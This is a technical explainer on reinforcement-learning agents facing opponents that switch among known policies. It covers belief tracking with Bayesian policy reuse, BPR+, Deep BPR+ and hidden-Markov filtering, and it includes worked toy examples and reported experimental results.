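# Adapting to opponents that switch policy during play: tracking a belief over known policies and choosing a response

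## The problem: a hidden opponent policy that changes during play

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot controller, by letting it try actions and strengthening the ones that earn reward. Much of its theory concerns a single agent in an environment whose rules don't change. When other agents share the environment, the best action depends on their behavior, which may change without notice. In the version of the problem treated here, the other agent follows one of several policies, or ways of playing, that our agent already knows. The other agent hides which policy it is using and switches from time to time. Our agent keeps a running estimate of the current policy and uses it to choose a response prepared in advance.

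The literature calls the other agent the "opponent" even when it is a partner. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) uses the word for any other agent in the environment. This is convenient because much of the evidence comes from cooperative games. The survey's examples of switching include robot soccer teams that change between prepared behaviours as the match develops, and attackers who vary their methods so that security guards can't predict them.

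### Markov games and best responses

The standard model is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. At every step the game is in some state, such as the positions of all the players on a grid, and all agents choose their actions at the same time. The state and the actions determine the probability of each next state and the reward each agent receives. An episode is one play of the game from its start state to its end.

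A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A best response to an opponent's policy is the policy that earns the most reward against it over the whole episode. So the best policy in a Markov game generally depends on the opponent's policy.

Suppose now that our agent treats the opponent as part of the scenery. Its chance of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

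$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

where $b$ runs over the opponent's possible actions, $\pi$ is the opponent's policy and $T$ is the game's own rule for moving between states. $T$ never changes. As long as $\pi$ stays fixed too, $P$ is fixed, and as Hernandez-Leal and colleagues point out, ordinary single-agent learning algorithms are then enough. When the opponent switches, $P$ changes although nobody has touched the rules. An environment whose probabilities shift in this way is non-stationary. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, make the same observation about teammates.

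When the opponent switches policy, a learner's past experience no longer describes the game it is playing, and the policy it was working towards is no longer the right one. Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call this the moving-target problem.

### Two banks and a loop

If the opponent uses only a few known policies, the agent can train a good response to each in advance, because the environment is stationary against any one of them. During play, the agent then only has to work out which policy it is facing.

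This takes two stored sets of policies. The opponent bank holds the policies that the agent assumes the opponent chooses from, and the response bank holds the agent's own policies, usually one trained against each entry in the opponent bank. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (Mridul, Khan and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which two predators hunt two prey on a ten-by-ten grid and earn 100 points for catching both. Predator B, the "opponent", chases either Prey X or Prey Y. The opponent bank holds one policy for each of B's two targets, each trained for up to a million iterations, and the response bank holds two policies for Predator A, one trained against each of B's.

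During play the agent repeats five steps:

1. Observe the state and the action that the opponent took.
2. Score each policy in the opponent bank, typically by its likelihood, which is the probability that the policy gave to the observed action in that state.
3. Update the belief, meaning the probabilities the agent assigns to the policies in the bank.
4. Choose a response from the response bank in the light of the belief.
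5. Take the action that the response prescribes, and go back to the start.

Some methods keep an error score for each candidate policy instead of a probability, but they follow the same loop. Step 4 takes more than picking the response paired with the likeliest policy. Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026) stress in *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* that this response may not earn the most, so it is worth keeping identification and choice separate.

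### Three kinds of changing opponent

The term "non-stationary opponent" often means different things in different papers, and a method that copes with one kind of change may be useless against another.

In the mildest case, the opponent switches only between episodes. In *Learning to Play against Any Mixture of Opponents* (2020), the opponent draws a policy at the start of each episode and keeps it to the end. Kalanther and colleagues use the same setup, although their agent may revise its own response at every step. In *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (2024), the switch comes only after several episodes. The agent played a cooperative cooking game for five episodes with one set of partners and five with another, without knowing when the swap would come. It succeeded 43.5% of the time, compared with 55.3% when its partners never changed.

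When an opponent switches policy only between episodes, whole episodes can serve as evidence of which policy it is using. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018) relies on this and updates the belief from the average reward over the last several episodes. If the opponent switched halfway through an episode, that episode's reward would be unreliable evidence because it would come from two policies.

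Switches within an episode are harder because the agent has to notice the switch and react while the game is still running. *Ad Hoc Teamwork with Behavior Switching Agents* (Ravula, Alkoby and Stone, 2019) describes a game in which reacting too late can lose the episode. Two predators must capture the same prey, and a predator that begins a capture can never let go. If the agent grabs the prey its partner was chasing before the switch, and the partner then grabs a different one, the episode is lost.

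*Fast Teammate Adaptation in the Presence of Sudden Policy Change* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) gives a general formal version of the problem. The game draws a random waiting time and counts it down by one at every step. When it runs out, a new set of teammates takes over and the game draws another waiting time. Ravula and colleagues had studied sudden changes within an episode four years earlier, and Sarratt and Jhala (2015) had done so before them in *RAPID*, though Zhang, Yuan and colleagues believed that nobody had. Both earlier papers worked with a single partner on small grids or mazes.

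Some experiments fall between the two cases. In the predator game of Mridul and colleagues, Predator B switches policy every 100 steps, while an episode lasts at most 40. A switch can happen mid-episode, but no episode contains more than one, and at least three in five contain none. In *BSI-PT*, Lee, Huang and colleagues handle the two time scales separately, combining one method that infers the opponent's strategy across episodes with another that tracks its policy within an episode.

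Some opponents change gradually because they are themselves learning. Davies, Tian and Wang start from this case in *Learning to Model Opponent Learning*, where the other agents' learning makes the environment non-stationary. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues distinguish slow from abrupt change by its size. A slowly adapting opponent moves only a small, bounded distance from its previous policy at each step, whereas an abrupt one may switch to any policy. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that drift makes inference harder because the recorded interactions no longer come from one stable set of policies.

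A bank of fixed policies suits an opponent that jumps between policies much better than one that drifts. A drifting opponent may spend most of its time between the policies in the bank, and there is no single step at which it switches. The natural measures of change can also disagree. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) counts how many times the opponent's policy changes, partly because a measure of total variation can grow in proportion to the length of play even when the opponent switched only once. For a slow learner, the total variation can be small while the number of switches is large, since every update counts as a switch.

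### What the agent sees and what stays hidden

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort settings by how much the agent can observe. In the most limited setting, it sees only its own rewards. In the next, it also sees the opponent's actions, and in the one after that, the opponent's payoffs as well. In the most informed setting, it knows the full reward function from the start. To score policies by likelihood, the agent must see at least the opponent's actions and enough of the state to know what each candidate policy would have done there. Ravula and colleagues assume that both agents share the same view of the state. In Mridul and colleagues' experiment, predator A sees the whole grid, its own rewards and B's actions. Kalanther and colleagues don't assume a full view, so their agent has to rely on its own history of partial observations.

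The opponent's intent stays hidden in all of these. Predator A can only infer which prey B is after from B's moves, and a move is informative only where the candidate policies differ. If both prey lie to the left, a step to the left barely changes A's belief. In Sarratt and Jhala's maze game, where two "cops" must corner a robber together, the first few steps were often too ambiguous for any method of updating the belief to tell one target from another.

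The switching schedule is hidden too. A switching interval is the number of steps for which the opponent keeps one policy, and a change point is the step at which it switches to another. Experimenters have set these in various ways. One partner in Sarratt and Jhala's game changes target on the eighth turn. Another changes at random, with a probability that is 0.2 per turn when all the robbers are equally far away and rises as its current target gets farther away relative to the others. The second partner is arguably more lifelike, since people do abandon goals that have moved out of reach, but the state of the game can then help predict when a switch is coming, and most of the methods don't use that information.

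An agent that does not know the switching schedule can make two opposite errors. It may keep trusting an outdated estimate after a switch, and the number of steps until its estimate matches the new policy is the detection delay. It may also declare a switch that never happened, which is a false alarm, and discard a correct estimate. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva describe the same tension in cooperative learning, where agents that react too slowly rely on stale experience and agents that react too readily discard useful knowledge. They also separate detection from adaptation, since an agent can detect a change without knowing how to respond to it.

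### Where the method comes from

Hidden-mode Markov decision processes, introduced in 1999, assume a world that jumps between a few fixed modes. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that adding a strategy outside the original set makes an agent using this model respond badly after most switches. Research on repeated games, where the same players meet in the same small game round after round, produced MDP-CL (2014) and DriftER (2017), which learn a model of the opponent and watch for signs that it no longer fits. Policy reuse came from single-agent learning. *Bayesian Policy Reuse* (Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy, 2015) considered an agent that faces an unlabelled variant of a familiar task and picks from a library of policies it learned offline, guided by signals that correlate with performance. Replacing the tasks with opponents gives something close to the two banks. An extension called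 BPR+ did this in 2016, and *Towards a Fast Detection of Opponents in Repeated Stochastic Games*, by Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers, applied policy reuse to agents that meet a series of different opponents.

By 2016, researchers were applying deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, to the problem. In 2017, Everett introduced the Switching Agent Model (SAM) in *Learning Against Non-Stationary Agents with Opponent Modeling & Deep Reinforcement Learning*. SAM is meant to handle both gradual and sudden changes, and Mridul and colleagues' OPS-DeMo builds on it. Meanwhile, a separate community had been studying ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent must cooperate with teammates it has never met. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) reports that the common approach is to assume a set of teammate "types", each a policy, and keep a Bayesian belief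 over them. Some methods then select from a stock of expert policies, which is the two-bank design under other names. A more recent alternative replaces the explicit banks with a trained network that adapts using the history of play it receives as input. So far this has not worked well with unfamiliar partners. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) compared average returns in the first and last 20 episodes with the same partner and found only small gains across the methods it tested.

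### The two-move example

A toy case makes the arithmetic easy to follow. At each step the opponent moves left or right. Under policy A it moves left with probability 0.8, and under policy B with probability 0.2. The agent sees every move but not the policy behind it, and the opponent may switch between A and B at any step. The agent has three responses, with these average payoffs per step:

| Response | Against policy A | Against policy B |
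|---|---|---|
| Response to A | 10 | −10 |
| Response to B | −10 | 10 |
| Safe response | 4 | 4 |

The payoffs are averages, so a single reward does not identify the opponent's policy. For example, the same averages result if the response to A wins 16⅔ whenever the opponent moves left and loses 16⅔ whenever it moves right, while the response to B does the opposite. Under these rules, the reward adds no information beyond the opponent's move.

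The safe response is not a best response to either policy, but it is useful when the agent is unsure which one it faces. At even odds, each specialised response averages zero, while the safe one yields 4. An agent that keeps playing the response to A after the opponent has switched to B gets −10 per step when it could have had 10, so each step of delay in detecting the switch reduces its total payoff by 20.

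## Scoring the candidate policies from what the agent observes

To work out which policy the opponent is using, the agent needs observations that are more likely under some candidate policies than under others. It can use the total reward of an episode, the reward from a single step, the next state of the game or the opponent's action. Some of these arrive much sooner and carry much more information than others, so the choice of observation largely determines how quickly the agent can notice a switch.

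### Bayesian policy reuse

In Bayesian policy reuse (BPR), Rosman and colleagues treat choosing a stored policy as an inference problem. Here opponent policies replace BPR's tasks, so $\tau$ is a policy in the opponent bank and $\rho$ is a response in the response bank. Before play begins, the agent tries every response against every opponent policy, records the results, and uses them to build two probability models.

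The performance model, $P(U \mid \tau, \rho)$, gives the distribution of the return $U$, meaning the total reward of an episode, when the agent plays $\rho$ against $\tau$. The agent uses it to judge which response will pay. The observation model, $P(\sigma \mid \tau, \rho)$, gives the distribution of a signal $\sigma$, which can be any information that reaches the agent during play and correlates with performance. The agent uses this one to judge which opponent it is facing. After playing $\rho_t$ and receiving $\sigma_t$, it updates its belief $\beta$ by Bayes' rule:

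$$\beta_t(\tau) = \frac{P(\sigma_t \mid \tau, \rho_t)\,\beta_{t-1}(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} P(\sigma_t \mid \tau', \rho_t)\,\beta_{t-1}(\tau')}$$

The numerator is the old belief in $\tau$ times the probability of the signal under $\tau$. Dividing by the denominator makes the new beliefs sum to one.

Rosman and colleagues illustrate this with a robot golfer that can't measure the distance to the hole. The robot has practised on holes at 110, 150, 170 and 220 yards and has learned how its shots with each of four clubs tend to land on each hole. On a new hole of 179 yards, its first shot goes 35 yards too far, which the robot can register only as "between 20 and 50 yards over". That result is most likely on the 170-yard practice hole, so the robot switches to the club that suited that hole, which is also the right club here. One shot with the wrong club was enough because the observation model gives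 the likely results of every club on every hole. Similarly, an agent that plays a poor response to its opponent still gets evidence about which response would be better.

The speed of this process depends on which signal the agent uses. Rosman and colleagues compared three signals in a simulated telephone service that had to identify which of 20 language models suited a caller. Over 1,000 calls, the agent lost the least reward when it used the full record of states, more when it used the individual rewards, and most when it used only the return of the whole call. With enough calls, all three signals led to the right choice. The ranking partly reflects the experiment's design, which allowed only two returns, 10 for a successful call and −3 for any other.

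### Why an episode's return hides a switch

BPR commits to one response per episode and assumes that $\tau$ stays the same throughout. When the signal is the return, BPR fails if the opponent switches policy mid-episode. In the two-move example, if the agent plays the response to A for a 20-step episode, the expected return is 200 if the opponent follows A throughout and −200 if it follows B throughout. If the opponent follows A for ten steps and B for the other ten, the expected return is zero, which corresponds to ten left moves and ten right moves. That outcome is equally likely under A and B, so the episode leaves the belief unchanged.

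Because the return is a sum, it would also have been the same, on average, if the opponent had started with B and ended with A, although the agent should then prepare for A in the next episode. Even an unambiguous return would have come ten steps after the switch, by which time the agent would have lost 200 points compared with the best response.

*Efficient Bayesian Policy Reuse with a Scalable Observation Model* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) raises two objections to using the return. Some applications have very long episodes, so the agent waits too long for its signal. The return is also just one number, which can be nearly the same for two very different policies.

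### BPR+: a reward after every round

BPR+ extends the method to opponents that switch. In *Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents*, Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues (2016) tested it on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Each player scored 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 4 and the other player scored 0. The opponent bank contained Bully, which always defects; Tit-for-Tat, which copies the agent's previous move; and Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise.

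The opponent changed strategy once, halfway through a game of 100 rounds. When the opponent switched from Tit-for-Tat to Bully, BPR+ detected the change within 3 rounds. A priori MDP-CL, an earlier method that was also given the possible strategies but explored at random to tell them apart, took more than 30 rounds to reach the best reward. Across all six ordered pairs of strategies, BPR+ averaged 2.23 points per round, compared with 2.00 for A priori MDP-CL and 2.33 for an agent that was told of each switch immediately.

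BPR+ could react this quickly because the game gave a reward after every round. The algorithm treats each round as a complete episode, in which the agent picks a response, gets a reward and updates its belief. The opponent switched between rounds, so each reward came from play against a single strategy. The result therefore shows that BPR+ can track switches quickly during a long game, but not that it could handle a switch inside an episode that gives a reward only at the end.

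Even though it observed a reward every round, the agent missed one kind of switch, from Bully to Tit-for-Tat. The best reply to Bully is to defect. After the switch, Tit-for-Tat copies the agent's defections, so both players keep earning 1 point per round. In these games BPR+ averaged 0.99 points without extra exploration, when 2.0 was possible. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues therefore had the agent keep trying other moves, especially when recent rewards were low. Occasionally cooperating reveals Tit-for-Tat, because the opponent cooperates in return, and the average rose to 1.67. Exploring lowered the average slightly in most of the other pairings, for example from 1.95 to 1.90 when the opponent went from Tit-for-Tat to Bully.

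### Deep BPR+: adding the opponent's behaviour

Rewards can also fail to separate the candidates when the agent has guessed wrong. *A Deep Bayesian Policy Reuse Approach Against Non-Stationary Agents* (Zheng, Meng and colleagues, 2018) describes a cooperative game in which every mismatched pair of policies earns zero. An agent that gets zero learns that its guess was wrong, but the other candidates remain equally plausible, so it may have to try them one by one. The opponent may well switch again before the agent finds the right one.

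Their method, Deep BPR+, therefore looks at the opponent's moves as well as the reward. It fits a neural network to the moves that the opponent made during the episode and compares the result with a stored model of each policy in the bank. The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The belief becomes

$$\bar{\beta}_t(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\,P(U_t \mid \tau, \rho_t)\,\bar{\beta}_{t-1}(\tau)$$

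where $p(\tau)$ is inversely proportional to the divergence between the opponent's recent behaviour and policy $\tau$.

Zheng and colleagues tested it in three small grid games. In the first, two agents had to reach their own goals without colliding. In the second, they had to arrive at the same goal together, and the third was competitive soccer on a five-by-five pitch. The opponent had six policies in the first game and five in each of the others, and it switched policy every few episodes. As switches became more frequent, BPR+'s detection accuracy dropped sharply, while Deep BPR+'s stayed relatively high. In another test, the opponent kept each known policy for 5 to 20 episodes and also used two policies that were new to the agent. Agents that used the opponent's moves in their belief earned more in this test than agents that relied on reward alone.

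Deep BPR+ still changes its response only at the start of an episode, because it waits for the episode's return. Zheng and colleagues note that the agent could update at every step if it used the step rewards, but in their experiments it updates only once per episode.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Detecting Non-Stationary Opponents*, later compared the two methods with Bayes-Lab, their own method for agents that see only part of the game. A longer switch cycle means that the opponent switches less often:

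| Switch cycle | BPR+ | Deep BPR+ | Bayes-Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −103.9 ± 73.6 | −33.4 ± 89.4 | 23.9 ± 81.0 |
| 8 | 190.9 ± 112.3 | 326.5 ± 88.8 | 422.3 ± 82.5 |
| 10 | 376.1 ± 104.5 | 524.2 ± 96.8 | 604.3 ± 96.4 |
| 12 | 563.4 ± 106.0 | 728.8 ± 93.1 | 793.1 ± 90.5 |

Deep BPR+ earned more reward than BPR+ at every setting, though at a cycle of 4 the gap was smaller than the spread of either method's results. Frequent switching reduced the reward of all three methods by far more than the methods differed from one another.

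### Methods that update within an episode

*Efficiently tracking multi-strategic opponents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents a context-aware version of policy reuse designed for opponents that switch very often, including in the middle of an episode. It combines a belief updated within the episode, using models of the opponent's behaviour, with another that carries over from episode to episode. Lee and colleagues use the same two time scales in BSI-PT, and found that it predicted the opponent's policy more accurately than other BPR variants. Unlike these two methods, BPR and Deep BPR+ do not update their beliefs within an episode.

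*Accurate policy detection and efficient knowledge reuse against multi-strategic opponents* (2022), from the same group as the context-aware method, describes another problem with using returns. Some opponents are harder than others, so the best possible return depends on the opponent. An agent that treats a low return as a sign of a wrong guess may abandon a correct belief about a strong opponent.

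Mridul and colleagues argue that detection should not use reward at all. They criticize BPR+ and DPN-BPR+, the version of the deep method that Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2020) presented in *Efficient policy detecting and reusing for non-stationarity in Markov games*. In their view, because these methods rely on reward signals, they suit episodic games with consistent rewards and struggle to pinpoint sudden switches in continuous play. This is a fair objection to using the return, but it is weaker against BPR+ in the prisoner's dilemma, where the reward came every round and detection took three rounds. Still, many games don't give a reward after every move, and in those the opponent's actions are usually the earliest evidence available.

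### Scoring every action

When the signal is the opponent's action $b_t$ in state $s_t$, each candidate's score is simply its likelihood. The belief update becomes

$$\beta_{t+1}(\tau) \propto \pi_\tau(b_t \mid s_t)\,\beta_t(\tau)$$

and it runs at every step. *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (2025) uses a belief of this kind and spells out an assumption behind its model, that the opponents neither take account of history nor learn during play. The paper itself calls this a strong assumption. A simple form of memory does fit if it becomes part of the state. Tit-for-Tat, for instance, depends only on the agent's last move.

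If the agent can see both the state and the opponent's action, the next state and the reward provide no further information about which of the known policies the opponent is using, because they depend on the policy only through the action. Rewards still matter for choosing a response.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning*, apply the same idea to goals. A neural network estimates how likely each action would be under each possible goal, and the agent updates its belief at every step so that it can follow a co-player whose goal changes mid-episode. Early in an episode, the agent has seen few actions, so the accuracy of its belief depends heavily on its initial belief. The agent therefore bases its initial belief on what the co-player did in earlier episodes.

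Scoring actions one at a time also preserves their order, but the plain update ignores it. In the 20-step episode above, the agent would see mostly left moves for ten steps and then mostly right moves. The plain update multiplies the scores together, so after ten left and ten right moves it too would return to the starting belief. To use the order, the agent also needs a prediction step that allows for a switch between one action and the next.

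### How much evidence a step provides

With logarithms, the evidence from successive steps simply adds up. In the two-move example, a left move is four times as likely under A as under B, so it adds $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, to the logarithm of the odds on A. A right move subtracts the same amount. If the opponent really is following A, it moves left 80% of the time, and the average gain per step is

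$$0.8 \ln 4 - 0.2 \ln 4 = 0.6 \ln 4 \approx 0.83$$

This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of B from A. For a given state, the general formula is

$$D(A \,\|\, B) = \sum_b \pi_A(b \mid s) \ln \frac{\pi_A(b \mid s)}{\pi_B(b \mid s)}$$

and its unit, when one uses natural logarithms, is the nat. In the example the divergence is 0.83 nats in both directions, but usually the two directions differ. Suppose that A never moves right while B sometimes does. One right move then rules out A for good, while no number of left moves can completely rule out B.

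The divergence roughly indicates how long identification takes. Starting from even odds in the two-move example, the agent becomes more than 95% sure of A once it has seen three more left moves than right moves, which makes the odds 64 to 1. If A is active, this lead grows by 0.6 per step on average, so the agent needs five steps on average to reach it. If the two policies were more alike, moving left with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the divergence would fall to 0.02 nats and the agent would need a lead of 15 moves, which takes 150 steps on average. If such an opponent switched every 50 steps, the agent would usually still be unsure when the policy changed.

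In states where A and B give every action the same probability, every logarithm in the formula is zero and the belief doesn't move. The evidence per step over a whole game is therefore an average across the states that the players actually visit:

$$\bar{D} = \sum_s d(s)\, D\big(\pi_A(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_B(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

where $d(s)$ is the share of steps spent in state $s$. If A and B behaved as in the two-move example in a quarter of those steps and identically in the rest, the average would be about 0.21 nats, and reaching 95% would take around 20 steps instead of five.

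The agent has some control over this because its own moves affect which states come up. In the extreme case of the unnoticed switch from Bully to Tit-for-Tat, both strategies defect as long as the agent defects, so the divergence between them is zero. The agent could not have detected the switch from the opponent's actions any more than from the rewards. It has to cooperate at least once to reach a state in which the two strategies differ.

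Deep BPR+ uses the same divergence but departs from Bayes' rule. Over $n$ steps, the likelihood of a candidate shrinks roughly in proportion to $e^{-nD}$, where $D$ is its divergence from the opponent's observed behaviour, so a long record should count for much more than a short one. In Deep BPR+, the weight $p(\tau)$ is proportional to $1/D$, so a candidate with twice the divergence gets half the weight whether the agent has watched for ten steps or a hundred. Zheng and colleagues also multiply this weight by the likelihood of the return as if the two were independent. Since the opponent's moves helped to produce the return, some of the evidence may count twice.

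### Hidden and noisy actions

If the agent can't see the opponent's action, it can still score each candidate policy by how probable that policy makes the observed next state. The formula for $P(s' \mid s, a)$ in the previous section gives this probability when $\pi$ is the candidate policy.

Liu and colleagues do something similar for single-agent tasks. They train a model of each known task on a small number of samples to predict the next state and the reward. During play, they multiply the probabilities each model assigns to the observed transitions, and use that model's product to update the belief. This lets the agent learn from individual steps without waiting for the return. With opponents, the observed transitions can never be more informative than the opponent's action itself, and they are less informative whenever different actions can lead to the same next state.

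In the two-move example, a sensor that reports the wrong move 20% of the time removes about two thirds of the evidence. Under A, the sensor reports "left" with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, and under B with probability 0.32, so the divergence falls from 0.83 to 0.27 nats. An agent that knew about the noise would use these corrected probabilities. Otherwise, it would keep adding $\ln 4$ for each reported left move and gain about 0.50 nats of apparent evidence per step, nearly twice what the reports justify.

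Sometimes the agent cannot see the opponent. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) studied two agents competing for food on 11-by-11 grids with walls and a limited field of view. Their agent uses a transformer, a neural network suited to sequences, to estimate where the opponent is heading from up to 50 past observations. The network also receives the change from one view to the next, so it still has a clue to the opponent's direction after the opponent disappears at the edge of the visible area. The training opponent follows a fixed rule, but it abandons a target when it believes the other agent is closer, so its goal can change mid-episode.

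On the grid with seven scattered pieces of food, the agent depended more on its estimate of the opponent's goal when it could see less. An even split would be 3.5 pieces each. In the settings where training was stable, an agent that could see two cells in each direction collected 3.33. When Petran and Edelkamp blanked out its estimate, it collected 2.23, about half a piece less than an agent trained without one. With a view of five cells, blanking out the estimate reduced the agent's share from 3.50 to 3.02.

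The estimate helped little against an opponent that tracked the agent to take food just before the agent could. The advantage over an agent without the estimate was 0.12 with the shorter view and 0.02 with the longer one. Petran and Edelkamp explain that this opponent's intentions depend on the agent, which already knows its own plans. They ran only three training runs per setting. Blanking out the estimate also gives the network an input unlike those it trained on, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information.

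### The case against choosing one signal in advance

*Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single signal captures an opponent's intent in every game. Knowing the opponent's next action is enough in rock-paper-scissors, but strong play in chess also depends on positions several moves ahead.

In one study, four neural networks learned to predict the opponent's actions, the opponent's observations, future states of the game and the agent's own future rewards. Another network learned how much weight to give each of these four signals in a particular game. The tests covered a simplified form of poker, a predator-prey game with limited sight, a food-gathering game and a football scenario with six opponents. Each signal on its own did badly in at least one game. The weighted mixture matched or beat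 all four signals in three games, and only one signal beat it in poker.

Existing methods gave equally uneven results. A method built around future states did well in the food-gathering game, where the agent could see everything, but did worse than an agent with no model of the opponent in one version of the predator-prey game. Predictions of the agent's own rewards also contained information about the opponent. In all three games where Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues tried it, a simple classifier identified the opponent from the network's internal representation of those predictions with accuracy well above chance.

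This is compatible with the case for scoring actions, which applies when the agent can see the actions and already has an accurate model of every policy in the bank. The agents in these experiments had no such bank and, during testing, no direct access to their opponents' actions and observations. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues also judged the signals mainly by the reward they led to. For an agent with a known bank, their argument matters most when actions are hidden and the agent must decide which indirect evidence to trust. The opponents in these experiments never changed policy during an episode, so it is still unclear how quickly the mixture would respond to a switch.

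## Updating the belief when the opponent may have switched

Plain Bayesian updating treats all observations as coming from one policy. After a switch, earlier observations still count in full, so the new ones have to outweigh them before the agent's estimate changes. The usual fix is to allow, at every step, for the chance that the opponent has just switched.

### How plain Bayesian updating falls behind

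In the two-move example, each left move multiplies the odds on policy A by four, and each right move divides them by four. An agent that starts at even odds and has seen $n_L$ left moves and $n_R$ right moves therefore has

$$\frac{\beta(A)}{\beta(B)} = 4^{\,n_L - n_R}$$

Suppose the opponent follows A for 20 steps. On average it makes 16 left moves and 4 right moves, so the lead is 12 and the odds on A are about 17 million to one. The opponent then switches to B, and the lead shrinks by an average of 0.6 per step. The odds take about 20 steps to return to even, and the agent needs about five more to be 95% sure of B. If the opponent had followed A for 100 steps, the odds would take about 100 steps to return to even. An agent that keeps playing the response to A until the odds are even loses about 400 points in the first case and 2,000 in the second, compared with an agent that knew of the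 switch.

The lag equals the time already spent only because A and B are mirror images. In general, $n$ steps of A add about $n\,D(A \,\|\, B)$ nats of evidence for A, and each step of B removes about $D(B \,\|\, A)$, so the lag is about $n\,D(A \,\|\, B) / D(B \,\|\, A)$ steps. In the worst case the agent never recovers. If A never moves right, a single right move rules A out permanently, even if the opponent later switches back to it. Mirsky and colleagues warn that in ad hoc teamwork, too, a learner may be slow or unable to recognise that a teammate has changed type.

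Making each update gentler doesn't shorten the lag. If every move changed the odds by a factor of two instead of four, the agent would build up half as much evidence before the switch and lose it half as fast afterwards, so the lag would still be 20 steps. Sarratt and Jhala object on similar grounds to a gentler rule from earlier work on ad hoc teams. The rule keeps the agent from discarding a candidate too early, but over a long enough run the beliefs still move too far apart to reverse in reasonable time.

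### A prediction step before each update

A hidden Markov model describes a hidden state that changes at random from step to step and produces observations with known probabilities. Here the hidden state is the opponent's policy. The model's forward filter adds a prediction step before each update:

$$\beta_t^-(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} P(\tau \mid \tau')\,\beta_{t-1}(\tau')$$

$$\beta_t(\tau) \propto \pi_\tau(b_t \mid s_t)\,\beta_t^-(\tau)$$

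$P(\tau \mid \tau')$ is the probability that an opponent following $\tau'$ at one step follows $\tau$ at the next. The first line moves some belief from each policy to the policies the opponent might have switched to, and the second applies the ordinary update.

With two policies, a single number can describe the switching. The hazard rate $h$ is the assumed probability that the opponent switches at the next step, and the prediction for A becomes

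$$\beta^-(A) = (1-h)\,\beta(A) + h\,\beta(B)$$

With a hazard rate of 0.05, the opponent switches once every 20 steps on average. Starting from even odds, three left moves in a row raise the belief in A to 0.80, 0.93 and 0.97. If the run continues, the belief levels off near 0.983, and six left moves are enough to bring it within 0.001 of that limit. One right move then lowers the belief to about 0.78, a second to 0.43 and a third to 0.16. The belief therefore falls just as quickly whether the opponent has followed A for 20 steps or 200.

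The drawback is false alarms. An opponent still following A moves right one time in five, so two right moves in a row occur by chance about once in 30 steps. Each time, the belief in A drops below half even though the opponent hasn't switched. The belief usually recovers quickly, because the next move is to the left four times in five, and one left move raises it back to about 0.76.

The filter's arithmetic is correct even when it raises a false alarm. If the opponent really does switch every 20 steps on average, two right moves after a long run of left ones slightly favour B, and a belief of 0.43 in A is the right summary of that evidence. An agent that wants fewer false alarms can assume a lower hazard rate, but it then takes longer to notice real switches:

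| Hazard rate | Highest belief in A | Right moves in a row that bring it below half | Average wait for such a run under A | Average wait for such a run under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.925 | 1 | 5 steps | 1.25 steps |
| 0.05 | 0.983 | 2 | 30 steps | 2.8 steps |
| 0.01 | 0.997 | 3 | 155 steps | 4.8 steps |

Lowering the rate from 0.05 to 0.01 adds about two steps of delay per switch. Suppose the agent always plays the response to the likelier policy, so it loses 20 points on each step that it responds to the wrong one. If the opponent switches every 20 steps, the agent loses about 200 points per 100 steps to the extra delay, more than it saves by avoiding false alarms. If the opponent switches every 200 steps, it loses only 20 points per 100 steps to the delay, and the lower rate is better.

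The prediction step also matters in states where A and B act alike, since the opponent's moves there don't help tell them apart. Plain updating leaves the belief unchanged in these states, but the filter moves it back towards even odds because the opponent may have switched unnoticed. At a hazard rate of 0.05, ten such steps lower a belief from 0.983 to 0.67.

A prediction step cannot make up for weak evidence, though. If A moved left with probability 0.55 and B with probability 0.45, even an unbroken run of left moves would not raise the belief in A above 0.82 at this hazard rate. The filter removes the lag caused by old evidence, but it can still identify the new policy only from the moves the opponent makes after switching.

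### Where the switching probabilities come from

The filter needs values for $P(\tau \mid \tau')$, and an agent that has just met its teammate has no obvious source for them. Santarra (2016), in *Adapting Plans through Communication with Unknown Teammates*, uses a shortcut because exact Bayesian inference would require the agent to know or learn these probabilities. An agent that knows something about the switching schedule can use it to set the hazard rate. If the opponent switches at a known period, for example, the rate should be high when a switch is due and low otherwise. Sarratt and Jhala's randomly switching partner is more likely to abandon a distant target, so a filter could make the hazard rate depend on distance.

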